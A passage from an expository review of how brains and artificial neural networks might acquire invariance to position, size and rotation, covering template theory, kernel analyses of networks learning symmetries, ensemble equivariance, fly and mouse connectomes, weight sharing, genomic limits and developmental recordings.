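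To handle changes of size, a template should similarly cover a narrow range of spatial frequencies, a measure of how fine a pattern is. But a pattern confined to a small region always contains a wide range of frequencies, so no template can be ideal for both position and size. The best compromise is a Gabor function, a wave whose amplitude follows a bell-shaped curve. The receptive fields of simple cells look much like this, so template theory offers a reason for their shape as well as for the pooling that follows.

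Tony Lindeberg, a computer scientist in Stockholm, derived similar shapes from different assumptions. He worked out which receptive fields could handle the changes in an image when the viewer's distance, viewing direction or motion changes. He required that the responses change predictably with each of these, and that blurring an image to a coarser scale create no new detail. The solutions are bell curves and their derivatives, which also resemble the fields of simple cells. This adds a reason to expect equivariance at the first stage of vision, which later pooling could build on. The theory does not determine whether the fields come from evolution or learning, since either could arrive at the best solution.

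Template theory depends on an identity that fails for rotation in depth. The identity holds only if a single operation g turns the front view into the side view for every object, and no such operation exists. For example, a face and a life-size photograph of it can produce the same image from the front, but after a quarter turn the face appears in profile and the photograph appears as a thin line.

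For a single class of similar objects, though, an approximation may work. Most heads have a nose, ears and chin in roughly the same places, so their images change in similar ways as they turn. Over a small range of angles, these changes are also nearly linear. Anselmi and colleagues propose that a complex cell pools the views of a template face around one angle, such as 30°, and that other cells cover other angles. A new face should match the template well at the corresponding angle and badly at other angles. Each cell is then tolerant only around its own angle, and its tolerance extends to new faces but not to other objects such as chairs. Anselmi and colleagues note that this fits the separate regions for faces and bodies in the primate cortex, although such regions could exist for other reasons.

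Most of the practical support for the theory comes from HMAX, a computer model of the visual pathway in which the pooling step takes the maximum of its inputs. HMAX performs well on several sets of natural images, but its designers mostly built in its tolerance to position and size. Its success shows that pooled templates are useful for recognition, but it isn't evidence that a brain acquires them by watching things move.

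### Whether a standard network finds the same solution

In template theory, the system is built to pool over all the versions of one template. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ask whether standard networks can learn something equivalent from labelled examples. They compare the network to a child who can turn toys over in its hands but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides. If the child learns from the toys that turning an object does not change what it is, the child should also recognise a wardrobe lying on its back.

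In their main experiment, Perin and Deny used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and made copies of every digit rotated in equal steps around the circle, for example eight steps of 45°. They then removed the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5, from the training images and kept the other nine digits at every angle. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how to combine them. They repeated the test for each of the ten digits.

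All three networks did about as well on new images of digits at familiar angles as on the training images. They did much worse on the upright images of the incomplete digit, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. The networks improved with more angles, and therefore smaller steps between them, and succeeded when there were enough.

That improvement has two possible explanations. The networks may have needed more angles to learn that rotation does not matter, or the missing image may just have looked more like its nearest neighbours in training. Perin and Deny developed a theory that favours the second explanation.

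The theory applies to networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Under the usual scaling of the weights, training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, a much simpler method. A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to any two images, and the architecture determines it before training begins. The network's output for a new image is a weighted sum of that image's similarities to the training images.

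Suppose there are two digits, A with the label +1 and B with the label −1, each at N angles. Arrange the images alternately around a ring, A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and so on. In the ideal case, the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring. Each row of the table of similarities is then the same as the row above it, moved along by one place. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix. A Fourier transform turns it into 2N numbers, λ₀, λ₁ and so on, which measure how strongly the kernel represents patterns that vary slowly or quickly around the ring. The number λ_N belongs to the fastest pattern, +1, −1, +1, −1, which is exactly the pattern of the labels. If the network trains on every image except one, its error on that image is

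ε = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λₖ over all k).

The network's answer is 1 − ε times the correct label, so it chooses the wrong digit when ε is greater than 1.

The smallest case has two angles per digit, so there are four images. Let every image have a similarity of 1 to itself, p to each image of the other digit and q to the other image of the same digit. Then λ₀ = 1 + 2p + q, λ₁ = λ₃ = 1 − q, and λ₂ = 1 − 2p + q. The table shows the network's answer for a missing image of A, where the correct answer is +1.

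| Similarity to the other digit, p | Similarity between angles of one digit, q | Error ε | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the missing image looks more like B than like the other view of A, and the network confidently classifies it as B. In the second row, moving the two digits apart makes the answer barely correct. In the third row, making the two views of A more alike makes it correct by a reasonable margin. In all three rows, having seen B at every angle helps the network only by giving it something to contrast with A.

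Perin and Deny found the same two influences with real digits. In simple networks, λ_N rose with the distance between the two classes, and the average of the inverses rose with the density of each orbit, meaning how close together its images are. The error therefore falls when the classes are farther apart or the orbits are denser. Real digits do not form a perfectly regular ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make the matrix circulant. Even so, the formula tracked the errors of networks with one and five hidden layers across many pairs of digits.

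They also extended the calculation to all ten digits, with 13 handwritten examples of each, and compared it with a trained network of ordinary width. As they added angles, predicted and actual accuracy rose gradually and in similar ways. A network that had learned the rule for rotation might have shown a sudden jump in accuracy, but there was no such jump. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so a network that relies on resemblance may not group the two 4s together.

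Architecture can make a network invariant to shifts. A convolutional network that averages each feature over the whole image before its final step treats all shifted copies of a digit as identical. Their similarity is exactly 1, so in the formula λ₁ is zero, its inverse is infinite and the error vanishes. In Perin and Deny's tests, such a network recognised digits at the missing position perfectly. When they replaced the averaging with a fully connected layer, the network no longer generalised well, so weight sharing without pooling was not enough.

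The averaging network also made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits, though it had no built-in invariance to rotation. The formula did not predict these errors well. Perin and Deny speculate that the network detected local details, such as short strokes, that rotated copies of a digit share. An architecture designed for one kind of change may help with another, at least for simple figures.

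Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not already contain. The evidence is strong within the theory's assumptions, but these are restrictive. In an infinitely wide network of this type, the kernel never changes during training, whereas real networks can learn new features and so come to represent different images similarly. The networks that Perin and Deny trained behaved as the theory predicted, but the two researchers acknowledge that other starting weights, deeper networks or richer images might change the result.

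The training was also supervised, so the networks learned only from labels. A young animal gets few labels, but it sees successive views of the same object. Perin and Deny mention that networks trained to relate one view of an object to another have carried rotations over to new classes to some extent. Other groups have tested transfer in a wider range of trained networks.

### How much data a built-in invariance saves

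A learner with a built-in invariance might need much less experience, even if it could eventually acquire that invariance from examples. Anselmi and colleagues illustrated this with a simple classifier that told cars from aeroplanes by comparing new images with stored ones. It did well after a single example of each class when all the objects appeared in the same position, size, lighting and orientation. The task became much harder when these varied. They also calculated that if an object can appear anywhere in a window r times its own width and height, a linear classifier with a built-in invariance to shifts needs about r² times fewer examples than one without it.

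Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, calculated more exactly how much built-in invariance reduces the number of examples needed, both for kernel regression and for related networks with random first-layer weights. Suppose the learner must estimate a quantity that does not change when an image of d pixels shifts. If the quantity is a polynomial of degree ℓ in the pixel values, meaning it depends on products of up to ℓ pixels at a time, a standard kernel needs well over d^ℓ examples. A kernel with shift invariance built in needs well over d^(ℓ−1), fewer by a factor of d. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, so with ℓ = 2 the two thresholds are about 615,000 and 784 examples. If the quantity is invariant only to horizontal shifts, the reduction factor drops to the square root of d, which is 28.

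These results assume random images, shifts that wrap around at the edges and an invariance that holds exactly. Natural images are more predictable, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. On shifted MNIST digits, Mei and colleagues found that the invariant kernel still needed far fewer examples. As they included finer detail in the images, the saving at first grew in proportion and then levelled off, because the finest details vary little between images.

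Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved more generally that if a finite number of transformations leave the right answer unchanged, building in the invariance is equivalent to multiplying the number of examples by the number of transformations. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 possible shifts, so building in invariance to shifts makes one example as useful as 10,000. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, had already shown for a narrower set of problems that the gain can approach the number of transformations as the number of examples grows.

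Continuous transformations, such as rotation by any angle, bring a further gain because they reduce the number of dimensions in which the learner has to generalise. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result, the error shrinks with the number of examples n in proportion to

(1/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where d is now the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the target is. Take an object described by six points in space, which has 18 coordinates. Ignoring its position and orientation removes six of them. With s = 12, halving the error takes about 3.4 times as many examples in 18 dimensions but only 2.8 times as many in 12. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that, apart from constant factors, no method can do better.

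The savings also apply to template theory. In *Learning with Group Invariant Features*, Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015) showed that comparing an image with all transformed versions of random templates and pooling the results approximates an invariant kernel.

A learner can get the same benefit without any special architecture, but it needs many more training examples. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier proof that kernel regression gives identical results whether the invariance is built into the kernel or the training set contains every transformed copy of every example. For the 28-by-28 images, this means 784 copies of each. An animal might collect something like this set by following each object across its whole visual field, provided it knew that it was looking at the same object throughout. Adding the invariance only after learning helps little. Mei and colleagues showed that training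 a standard kernel on the original examples and then averaging its answers over all shifts of a new image is hardly better than not averaging. If the same is true of brains, an animal benefits most from pooling connections that are already in place when it starts to learn about objects.

This suggests why natural selection might favour such connections, since a young animal cannot wait for hundreds of thousands of examples, but it does not prove that brains have them.

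### Averages over many networks

Perin and Deny's conclusion seems to conflict with a result about ensembles. An ensemble averages the outputs of networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights and train separately. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training data contain every transformed version of every example. This holds at every stage of training and for every possible input, including images that are nothing like the training data. The individual networks are not equivariant, and their architecture need not favour the symmetry.

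*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) removed the assumption of infinite width, and its proof makes it clearer why the result holds. Rotating a network's input has the same effect on its answer as rotating its weights in the opposite direction instead. Suppose a network answers 0.9 for an image and 0.5 for the same image upside down. Rotating all its weights by 180° produces a partner network that answers 0.5 for the original image and 0.9 for the upside-down one. If the random starting weights are equally likely to produce either network, and the training data contain both orientations equally often, the two networks remain equally likely throughout training. Their average answer is 0.7 for both orientations. This argument does not depend on what the image shows, so it also applies to new objects.

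The architecture must still meet one condition, that the rotated weights are possible in the same network. Nordenfors and Flinth tested this with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks. Some ensembles had filters whose shape stayed the same after a quarter turn, and others did not. All the networks trained on handwritten digits in four orientations. The researchers then showed them photographs of objects such as cars, and counted the orientations, out of four, in which each ensemble gave the same answer as for the upright photograph. The averages were 3.89 for the symmetrical filters and 3.66 for the others. Neither average reached 4, partly because 1,000 networks only approximate the average over all possible starting weights. The ensembles whose filters did not meet the condition came closer to 4 than the theory can explain.

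Gerken and Kessel's experiments show that an ensemble can be much more invariant than its members. In one experiment, fully connected networks learned to calculate the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic elements, which does not change when the grid turns by 90°. On inputs unlike any in training, individual networks' answers varied between orientations by about 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. In another experiment, convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing and then classified handwritten digits at 16 angles. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer at 15.2 of the 16 angles on average, compared with 12.8 for individual networks.

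Standard networks can therefore acquire a generalised invariance from data alone if there are enough of them and the data are complete. Perin and Deny's networks were trained on incomplete data. Removing the upright 5s makes one orientation different from the others, so a network and its rotated partner are no longer equally likely after training, and the proof does not apply. Animals' experience is incomplete in the same way. They see trees, faces and furniture mostly upright, and they see many objects from only a few sides.

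A consistent answer can also be wrong. Gerken and Kessel's theorem holds even before training, when the ensemble's average answer carries no information about the image. An ensemble trained on clothing will label a handwritten digit as a garment, even if it gives the same answer at almost every angle.

It is uncertain whether anything in the brain corresponds to an ensemble. Downstream neurons pool the activity of many cortical neurons with different connections, which might cancel some of their individual differences. But the networks in these experiments were trained independently, whereas neurons in one brain affect one another's activity and so what each learns. The symmetry of the starting weights may be an even harder condition to meet. For shifts, a developing brain would have to be equally likely to form any given pattern of connections at every place in the visual field, but the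 primate retina and cortex devote far more cells to the centre of gaze than to the edges.

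## What wiring diagrams show, and where shared wiring could come from

The fruit fly's visual system comes much closer than a primate's to having the same connections at every place in the visual field. Each compound eye has about 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal lattice. The optic lobe behind the eye has layers made up of columns, one for each facet. Many types of neuron occur exactly once in every column. Researchers have traced these neurons and their synapses through electron-microscope images to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome.

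*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) turned part of this diagram into a working model. The researchers combined reconstructions of small regions into a template of how 64 cell types connect, then repeated it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The number of synapses between two neurons depends only on their types and on how many columns apart they are, so the template works like the filter of a convolutional network. This leaves 734 adjustable values: a resting voltage and a time constant (which sets how quickly the cell reacts) for each cell type, and a single value for the strength of each synapse between a given pair of connected types. Without the diagram, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million values.

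They set the 734 values by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, repeating the training to get 50 different solutions. They compared the simulated neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or dimming light. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as detectors of motion in particular directions. Models with the same wiring but random values still predicted the preferences for brightening and dimming well, but predicted direction preferences poorly. The wiring alone therefore accounts for some of what these neurons respond to, but their preference for direction also depends on the strengths of the connections. If those strengths repeat from column to column, the fly can detect the motion of a pattern it has never seen, anywhere in its visual field.

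Lappalainen and colleagues, however, assumed that the wiring repeats perfectly. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, examined how much real neurons of the same type differ, using a reconstruction of a whole fly brain. Dm3 cells come in three types, each with branches pointing in a different direction. Their main input comes from Tm1 cells, which occur once per column. Seung mapped the columns that supply each of 1,273 Dm3 cells and found that a typical cell gets its strong inputs from three columns in a line, so each type should respond to lines of a different orientation. Seung treats the average map for each type as a convolution filter. Individual cells resemble this average but don't match it exactly, even far from the edge of the eye, though errors in the reconstruction may account for some of the difference.

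The same diagram contains something like Hubel and Wiesel's pooling step. Three further cell types, each predicted to prefer a different orientation, all send signals to a group of about 50 neurons called LC15. A line at any orientation should excite at least one of the three types, and so excite LC15. Physiologists had already found that LC15 neurons respond to bars of any orientation, which agrees with the wiring. But nobody had recorded from the Dm3 cells, and most of Seung's other predictions are also untested. The diagram also leaves the function of some neurons open. Another group, LC10e, gets input from cells that prefer two different orientations. An LC10e neuron with a low threshold for firing would respond to a line at either orientation, while one with a high threshold would need both at once and might detect corners.

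The fly's genes probably specify much of this wiring, so the fly seems, in effect, to inherit an approximate convolution. Seung cites evidence that two of the three Dm3 types differ in which genes they use before the fly is an adult, although the molecules that steer their branches are still unknown.

### Discounting the strength of a smell

An odour is stronger near its source, so the fly's sense of smell has to cope with changes in concentration. Each receptor neuron on the antenna generally carries one type of receptor. All the neurons with that receptor send their signals to the same cluster of synapses in the brain, where they excite projection neurons. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, recorded from projection neurons while presenting an odour that excites only one type of receptor. When they mixed in a second odour that excites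 many other types, a projection neuron needed more input from its own receptors to reach the same response. Inhibitory neurons that link the clusters produce this effect, which grows with the total activity of the receptors.

Their model can be written as

R = x^1.5 / (σ^1.5 + x^1.5 + (m s)^1.5).

R is the projection neuron's response as a fraction of its maximum, x is the activity of its own receptor neurons, and s is the total activity of all receptor neurons. The constant m sets the strength of the inhibition, and σ is the input that would produce half the maximum response without inhibition.

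Suppose σ = 10 and m = 0.5, and an odour gives x = 20 for one projection neuron and x = 10 for another, with no other receptors active. A stronger dose then quadruples all receptor activity.

| Projection neuron | Weak dose | Strong dose |
|---|---|---|
| First, without inhibition | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Second, without inhibition | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| First, with inhibition | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Second, with inhibition | 0.26 | 0.34 |

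Without inhibition, both neurons approach their maximum, and the ratio of their responses, which helps to identify the odour, falls from 1.5 to 1.1. With inhibition, the responses change much less, and the ratio falls only from 1.9 to 1.7. If σ were zero, the dose would make no difference.

This tolerance extends to odours the fly has never smelled, because the inhibition depends only on the total activity. However, a stronger dose can also excite receptor types that did not react to the weaker one. This changes the relative activity of the receptor types, and dividing by the total cannot restore it.

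### Finding out what a cortical neuron ignores

The wiring of a mammal's visual cortex is harder to interpret because its neurons do not come in sets with one obvious member per position. Researchers first have to find out what each neuron responds to and what it ignores.

Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, developed a way to find a neuron's invariance manifold, a continuous family of images that all excite it equally. They started with a network that predicts how 458 V1 neurons in two macaques respond to natural images. For each neuron they studied, they trained a second, small network to draw images. This network takes a pixel's coordinates and a number z and outputs the pixel's brightness, so changing z changes the whole image. The training favours images that strongly excite the model of the neuron and that look different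 from each other when their z values are far apart.

For a simulated simple cell, the drawings were the same whatever the extra input, because that cell tolerates no change. For a complex cell, they covered all the phases of a striped patch. Separate example images would leave gaps that averaging cannot fill, because the average of two striped patches half a cycle apart is plain grey, which hardly excites a complex cell. In the macaque data, Baroni and colleagues found almost exact phase invariance in the complex cells they selected.

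In *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) used these families to compare neurons. They shifted, rotated, stretched or sheared all the images in one neuron's family together until the images excited a second neuron as strongly as possible. If every image then drives the second neuron close to its maximum, that neuron has at least the invariance of the first. The result can depend on which neuron's family is used. A simple cell's preferred image can fully excite a complex cell, but a complex cell's family includes phases that leave the simple cell silent.

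Among the 100 macaque neurons that the model predicted best, the researchers found five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells, and one of the smaller groups responded to textures like a checkerboard. The researchers settled on five partly by inspecting the images, which they have not yet shown to the monkeys. Still, both animals contributed neurons to every group, and a second model with a different architecture gave largely similar results. So neurons with receptive fields in different places seem to perform the same few operations, as one would expect if they shared weights. The similarity between neurons is looser than in a convolutional network, because two neurons can match even if one prefers a rotated and stretched version of the other's image.

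In mice, Ding, Tran and colleagues did show the computed images to the same animals. They found that many V1 neurons are invariant in only part of the receptive field. Such a neuron responds best to a particular pattern in one part and to any piece of a certain texture in the other. New images built with this structure drove the neurons 86% as strongly as images found without assuming it, compared with only 31% for images that treated the whole field as texture. A complex cell that pools identical simple cells across its whole field should tolerate shifts everywhere in it. If pooling produces the invariance of these mouse neurons, it must often cover only one part of the field.

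### Which cells connect in the mouse

*Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024) calls direct mapping of the circuits Hubel and Wiesel proposed "highly challenging or even impossible in mammalian brains". The MICrONS project is the largest attempt so far. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched films, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025).

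Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to study which neurons connect. They traced the outgoing fibres of 148 neurons to 4,811 partners whose responses they also knew. They compared these partners with neurons whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the same fibre but formed no synapse with it. Connected neurons responded more alike than pairs that came this close without connecting, both within V1 and within higher visual areas, and in both directions between them.

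The researchers then separated what a neuron responds to from where its receptive field lies. Fibres tended to run alongside the branches of neurons that were similar in both respects. Once two neurons were close enough to connect, the density of synapses rose with similarity in what they responded to, but not with the closeness of their receptive fields. Pooling over position needs this preference, because it joins neurons that respond to the same feature at somewhat different places. But the preference would also suit other circuits, such as one in which similar neurons reinforce each other's activity.

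Ding, Tran and colleagues looked in the same data for a rise in invariance from one neuron to the next. They could use only 19 sending neurons, all in the upper layers of V1, with 706 connected pairs. On their index, the receiving neuron scored higher than the sending one by 0.16 on average. Neighbours that could have connected but did not also scored higher than the sending neuron, by 0.14, so the result is weaker support for pooling than the 0.16 alone would be. The difference between the two increases is barely statistically significant. Less invariant neurons also formed more synapses for a given length of shared path, which fits a hierarchy in which less invariant cells send to more invariant ones.

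None of these maps shows a complex cell pooling simple cells with staggered receptive fields. Showing this would require identifying most of the inputs to one complex cell and recording what each responds to. The researchers have mainly traced each sending neuron to its many receivers instead, because extending a fibre by hand is laborious. Even a full list of inputs might not be enough. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* (2019) measured voltages inside complex cells and found that their sensitivity to phase at low contrast was already present below the threshold for firing. The paper attributes this to activity circulating among cortical neurons, so a complex cell's invariance may depend partly on the state of the surrounding network.

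The MICrONS mouse had been seeing for some time before its brain was mapped, so its wiring could have come from genes, experience or both. If two neurons that prefer vertical edges are connected by a synapse, molecular labels might have brought them together before the mouse saw anything. Or they might have connected at random, and Hebbian learning might have kept the synapse because vertical edges often excited both neurons. Spontaneous activity such as retinal waves could have had the same effect. Any of these processes could produce the same adult wiring.

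Ding, Fahey and colleagues showed that learning is a possible source of this wiring. They trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images, and after training its connections favoured similar units more than before, to about the same degree as in the mouse. Removing connections between similar units harmed the network's performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. The result makes it harder to treat the mouse's wiring as evidence of inheritance, but it does not show that the mouse learned the wiring.

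### Keeping thousands of synapses alike

A fly can get nearly equal connections in every column by building every column to the same plan. This is harder for a brain that has to learn its detectors. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 positions with one edge detector at each has 10,000 detectors. If each detector has nine inputs, a convolutional network stores nine numbers and uses them for all 10,000. During training, the computer calculates a correction at every position, adds them up and applies the total to the nine stored numbers. In a brain, the same detectors would have 90,000 separate synapses, in nine groups of 10,000, and all the synapses in a group would have to stay equally strong. If an edge in one corner strengthened a synapse there, the other 9,999 in its group would have to strengthen by the same amount, though most are on neurons that the edge never excited. Neuroscientists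 know of no signal that could do this.

A brain may not need exact equality. If a complex cell adds up detectors whose strengths vary by 10% from place to place, its response to a moving edge also varies by about 10%, so it still tolerates changes in the edge's position well. But something has to keep the variation that small as the animal learns.

Genetic repetition is a convincing explanation for shared wiring in the fly, where cell types with different preferred orientations look different under the microscope. It is less convincing for the cortex of a mouse or monkey. Biologists can sort cortical neurons into types by the genes they use, but they have not found a type that corresponds to a preference for vertical edges. And even if genes gave the neurons' synapses similar strengths at the start, those strengths could diverge as each neuron learned from its own part of the visual field.

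Detectors in different patches of the visual field might drift apart less if every patch received input with the same statistics. Edges occur everywhere, so neurons with local connections and the same learning rule could end up with much the same set of detectors in each patch. But the fifth neuron in one patch might prefer vertical edges and the fifth in the next horizontal ones, so some further process, such as the trace rule, would still have to connect detectors with the same preference to a complex cell. The statistics also vary across the visual field. A walking animal sees mostly ground in the lower half and often sky in the upper half.

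In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Mehta and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with locally connected networks, which have the layout of a convolutional network but separate weights at every position. Such networks recognise images considerably less well than convolutional ones. Training them on shifted copies of each image, much as eye movements shift the image on the retina, helped make the weights at different positions alike. But this took many shifts, and the networks still did worse than convolutional ones.

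Pogodin and colleagues then proposed that the network pause from time to time for a sleep-like phase. During this phase, all the neurons that should share weights receive the same input pattern x, and connections between them carry their average response. In simplified form, the weights of neuron i change by

Δwᵢ = −η (zᵢ − z̄) x,

where zᵢ is its response, z̄ is the average response of the group and η is the learning rate. A neuron that responds more than the average weakens its active synapses, and one that responds less strengthens them. Take two neurons with one synapse each, of strengths 0.8 and 0.4, and let x be 1 and η be 0.5. After one step the strengths are 0.7 and 0.5, after two they are 0.65 and 0.55, and they go on closing in on 0.6. Each synapse uses only its own input, its neuron's response and the group's average, so no synapse needs to know the strength of another.

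With these pauses, locally connected networks came close to convolutional ones on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This shows that a brain could approximately share weights using a local rule, but the wiring requirements are demanding. Neurons with nine inputs need at least nine different patterns to equalise all their synapses, and each pattern must reach the corresponding synapses at every position. The connections that deliver these patterns would themselves have to repeat accurately across the visual field. Nobody has yet recorded this kind of activity in a sleeping animal's cortex.

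The cortex may manage without shared weights. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) arranged the units of each layer on a flat sheet and gave each unit its own weights. Training penalised differences in weights between neighbouring units, but not between distant ones. The sheets developed smooth maps of preferred orientation, like those in the cortex of monkeys and cats, and clusters of units that preferred particular kinds of object. People recognise objects better in some parts of the visual field than in others, and these networks reproduced that unevenness better than convolutional networks did. This counts against exact weight sharing as a description of human vision, since a brain with identical detectors everywhere should not have such strong preferences for position. Similarity between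 neighbours is also easier to arrange in tissue than equality across the whole visual field, but it explains less well how a new object seen only on the left could be recognised on the far right.

### Learning a convolution from images

The designers of all these networks decided in advance to connect each unit to a small patch. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, removed that restriction. They connected every hidden unit to every pixel in a network with one hidden layer, then trained it to distinguish two classes of artificial images that differed only in how far the similarity between nearby pixels extended. Many hidden units developed strong weights in only one small region, and together these regions covered the image. The weights within them matched the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

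The result depended on the statistics of the images. If pixel values follow a Gaussian distribution, the correlations between pairs of pixels capture all the structure in the images. When those correlations are the same at every position, their table is circulant, like the table of similarities in Perin and Deny's theory. Its basic components are waves that stretch across the whole image, so nothing in the data encourages a unit to specialise in one region. Ingrosso and Goldt confirmed this by training networks on Gaussian images, and no local fields appeared. Their other images had the same pairwise correlations but also had sharp borders between light and dark areas, as photographs do. These borders create local patterns among four or more pixels that pairwise correlations miss.

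So a network can learn part of what convolutional architecture usually provides. This does not contradict Perin and Deny. Their theory covers networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training, whereas the hidden units here learned new features. But the images in this experiment had the same statistics at every position, unlike an animal's surroundings, and the task was much simpler than recognising objects. The network also learned only the repeated detectors, and would still need to pool them correctly to tolerate shifts of a new object.

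### How much a genome can specify

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argues that animals are born with much of their ability, and that the limited size of the genome shapes how they can inherit it. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The list would therefore need about 600,000 times the capacity of the entire genome. For the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, the list would need only about 58,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million.

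A human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests it favours simple, repeated circuits, which may also generalise better. Weight sharing illustrates the saving by replacing 90,000 numbers with nine in the grid of edge detectors.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) simulated the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave every neuron in an artificial network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. It had too few adjustable values to treat every pair separately, so it had to find regularities. The researchers trained it so that the large network would perform well before it learned anything itself. They could compress several standard networks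 by a few orders of magnitude, and the large networks' performance before learning sometimes approached that of fully trained ones. On the harder problems, networks that started from compressed weights also learned new tasks and datasets more easily.

These simulations show that a compact rule can encode useful abilities and that compression can act as an inductive bias. They are weaker evidence about real genomes, because the training used gradient descent, which calculates how each value should change to reduce the error, whereas evolution has only variation and selection. The simulations also do not test whether a bottleneck produces generalised invariance, because they examined whether networks learned a new set of data faster, not whether they could recognise a new object after it had moved.

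The human genome is too small to store an arbitrary list of the brain's synapses, but a short program can generate an intricate pattern, as a few lines of code can generate millions of digits of π. A small genome therefore doesn't imply a simple or repetitive brain. Lack of space in the genome also doesn't explain every case of repetition. A list of the 1.5 million connections in Lappalainen and colleagues' model would take about 23 million bits, and the fly's genome holds more than ten times that. Flies may repeat their columns because repetition improves vision, or because the same developmental steps are easy to run many times.

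A genome can also save space by leaving the details of the wiring to experience. It could specify a learning rule and rough connections between cell types, and the images reaching the eye could supply the rest. This scheme would fit Zador's calculation as well as an inherited convolution does.

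## Recordings from animals with altered visual experience

Researchers separate inherited wiring from wiring shaped by experience by changing what a young animal sees and then recording from its neurons. The simplest method is to raise the animal in the dark. If its neurons then lack some property, vision must be necessary for that property, but the experiment does not show what vision contributes.

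In *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, Roy, Christie and colleagues (2018) call experience instructive if its content determines what neurons come to respond to. Hearing speech is instructive for children, who learn French if the people around them speak French. Experience is permissive if it only allows development to reach an outcome that is already settled. Water is permissive for a bean seed, which needs it to grow, but the amount of water doesn't determine what kind of plant the seed becomes. Experience can also maintain a property that was there from the start and would otherwise fade.

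An animal raised in the dark would lack the property whichever of these was true. To show that experience is instructive, researchers have to change what the animal sees and find a matching change in its neurons. For an invariance, a good test is to show an animal one object regularly turning into another and see whether its neurons start to respond to both in the same way.

### What is there before an animal sees

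In 1963, Hubel and Wiesel reported recordings from kittens that had never seen patterns. Many cells in the kittens' V1 already preferred edges of one orientation, though they responded more sluggishly than cells in adult cats.

Kittens open their eyes about a week after birth and ferrets after about a month, but some light reaches the retina through the closed lids before then. Roy and colleagues recount that ferrets develop orientation selectivity even without this dim, blurred vision, if raised in the dark from before the age at which light through the lids can affect the cortex. Normal vision then strengthens the selectivity, and sewing both eyes shut weakens it. Experience therefore seems to refine and maintain existing orientation selectivity.

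The early selectivity is unreliable, though. In *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues (2022) imaged activity in the visual cortex of ferrets from three days before natural eye opening to about a week after it, opening the lids of the youngest animals early. A grating produced strong activity in the youngest cortex, arranged in distinct patches as in older animals. But the pattern of patches changed from one presentation of the same grating to the next, and it drifted even while the grating stayed on the screen. A weak preference for orientation appeared only in the average of many presentations. Four days after eye opening, the patterns repeated much more reliably. A neuron needs this reliability before it can respond the same way to an edge in different places, and in ferrets the reliability develops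 with visual experience.

Orientation selectivity is also not an invariance. Complex cells are the ones that matter for invariance, and evidence about them at this age is scarce. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, a 2014 modelling study, reported no known recordings describing complex cells around the time of birth. It predicted that at least a preliminary form of them would be present, especially in animals such as foals, which can follow their mothers within an hour of birth.

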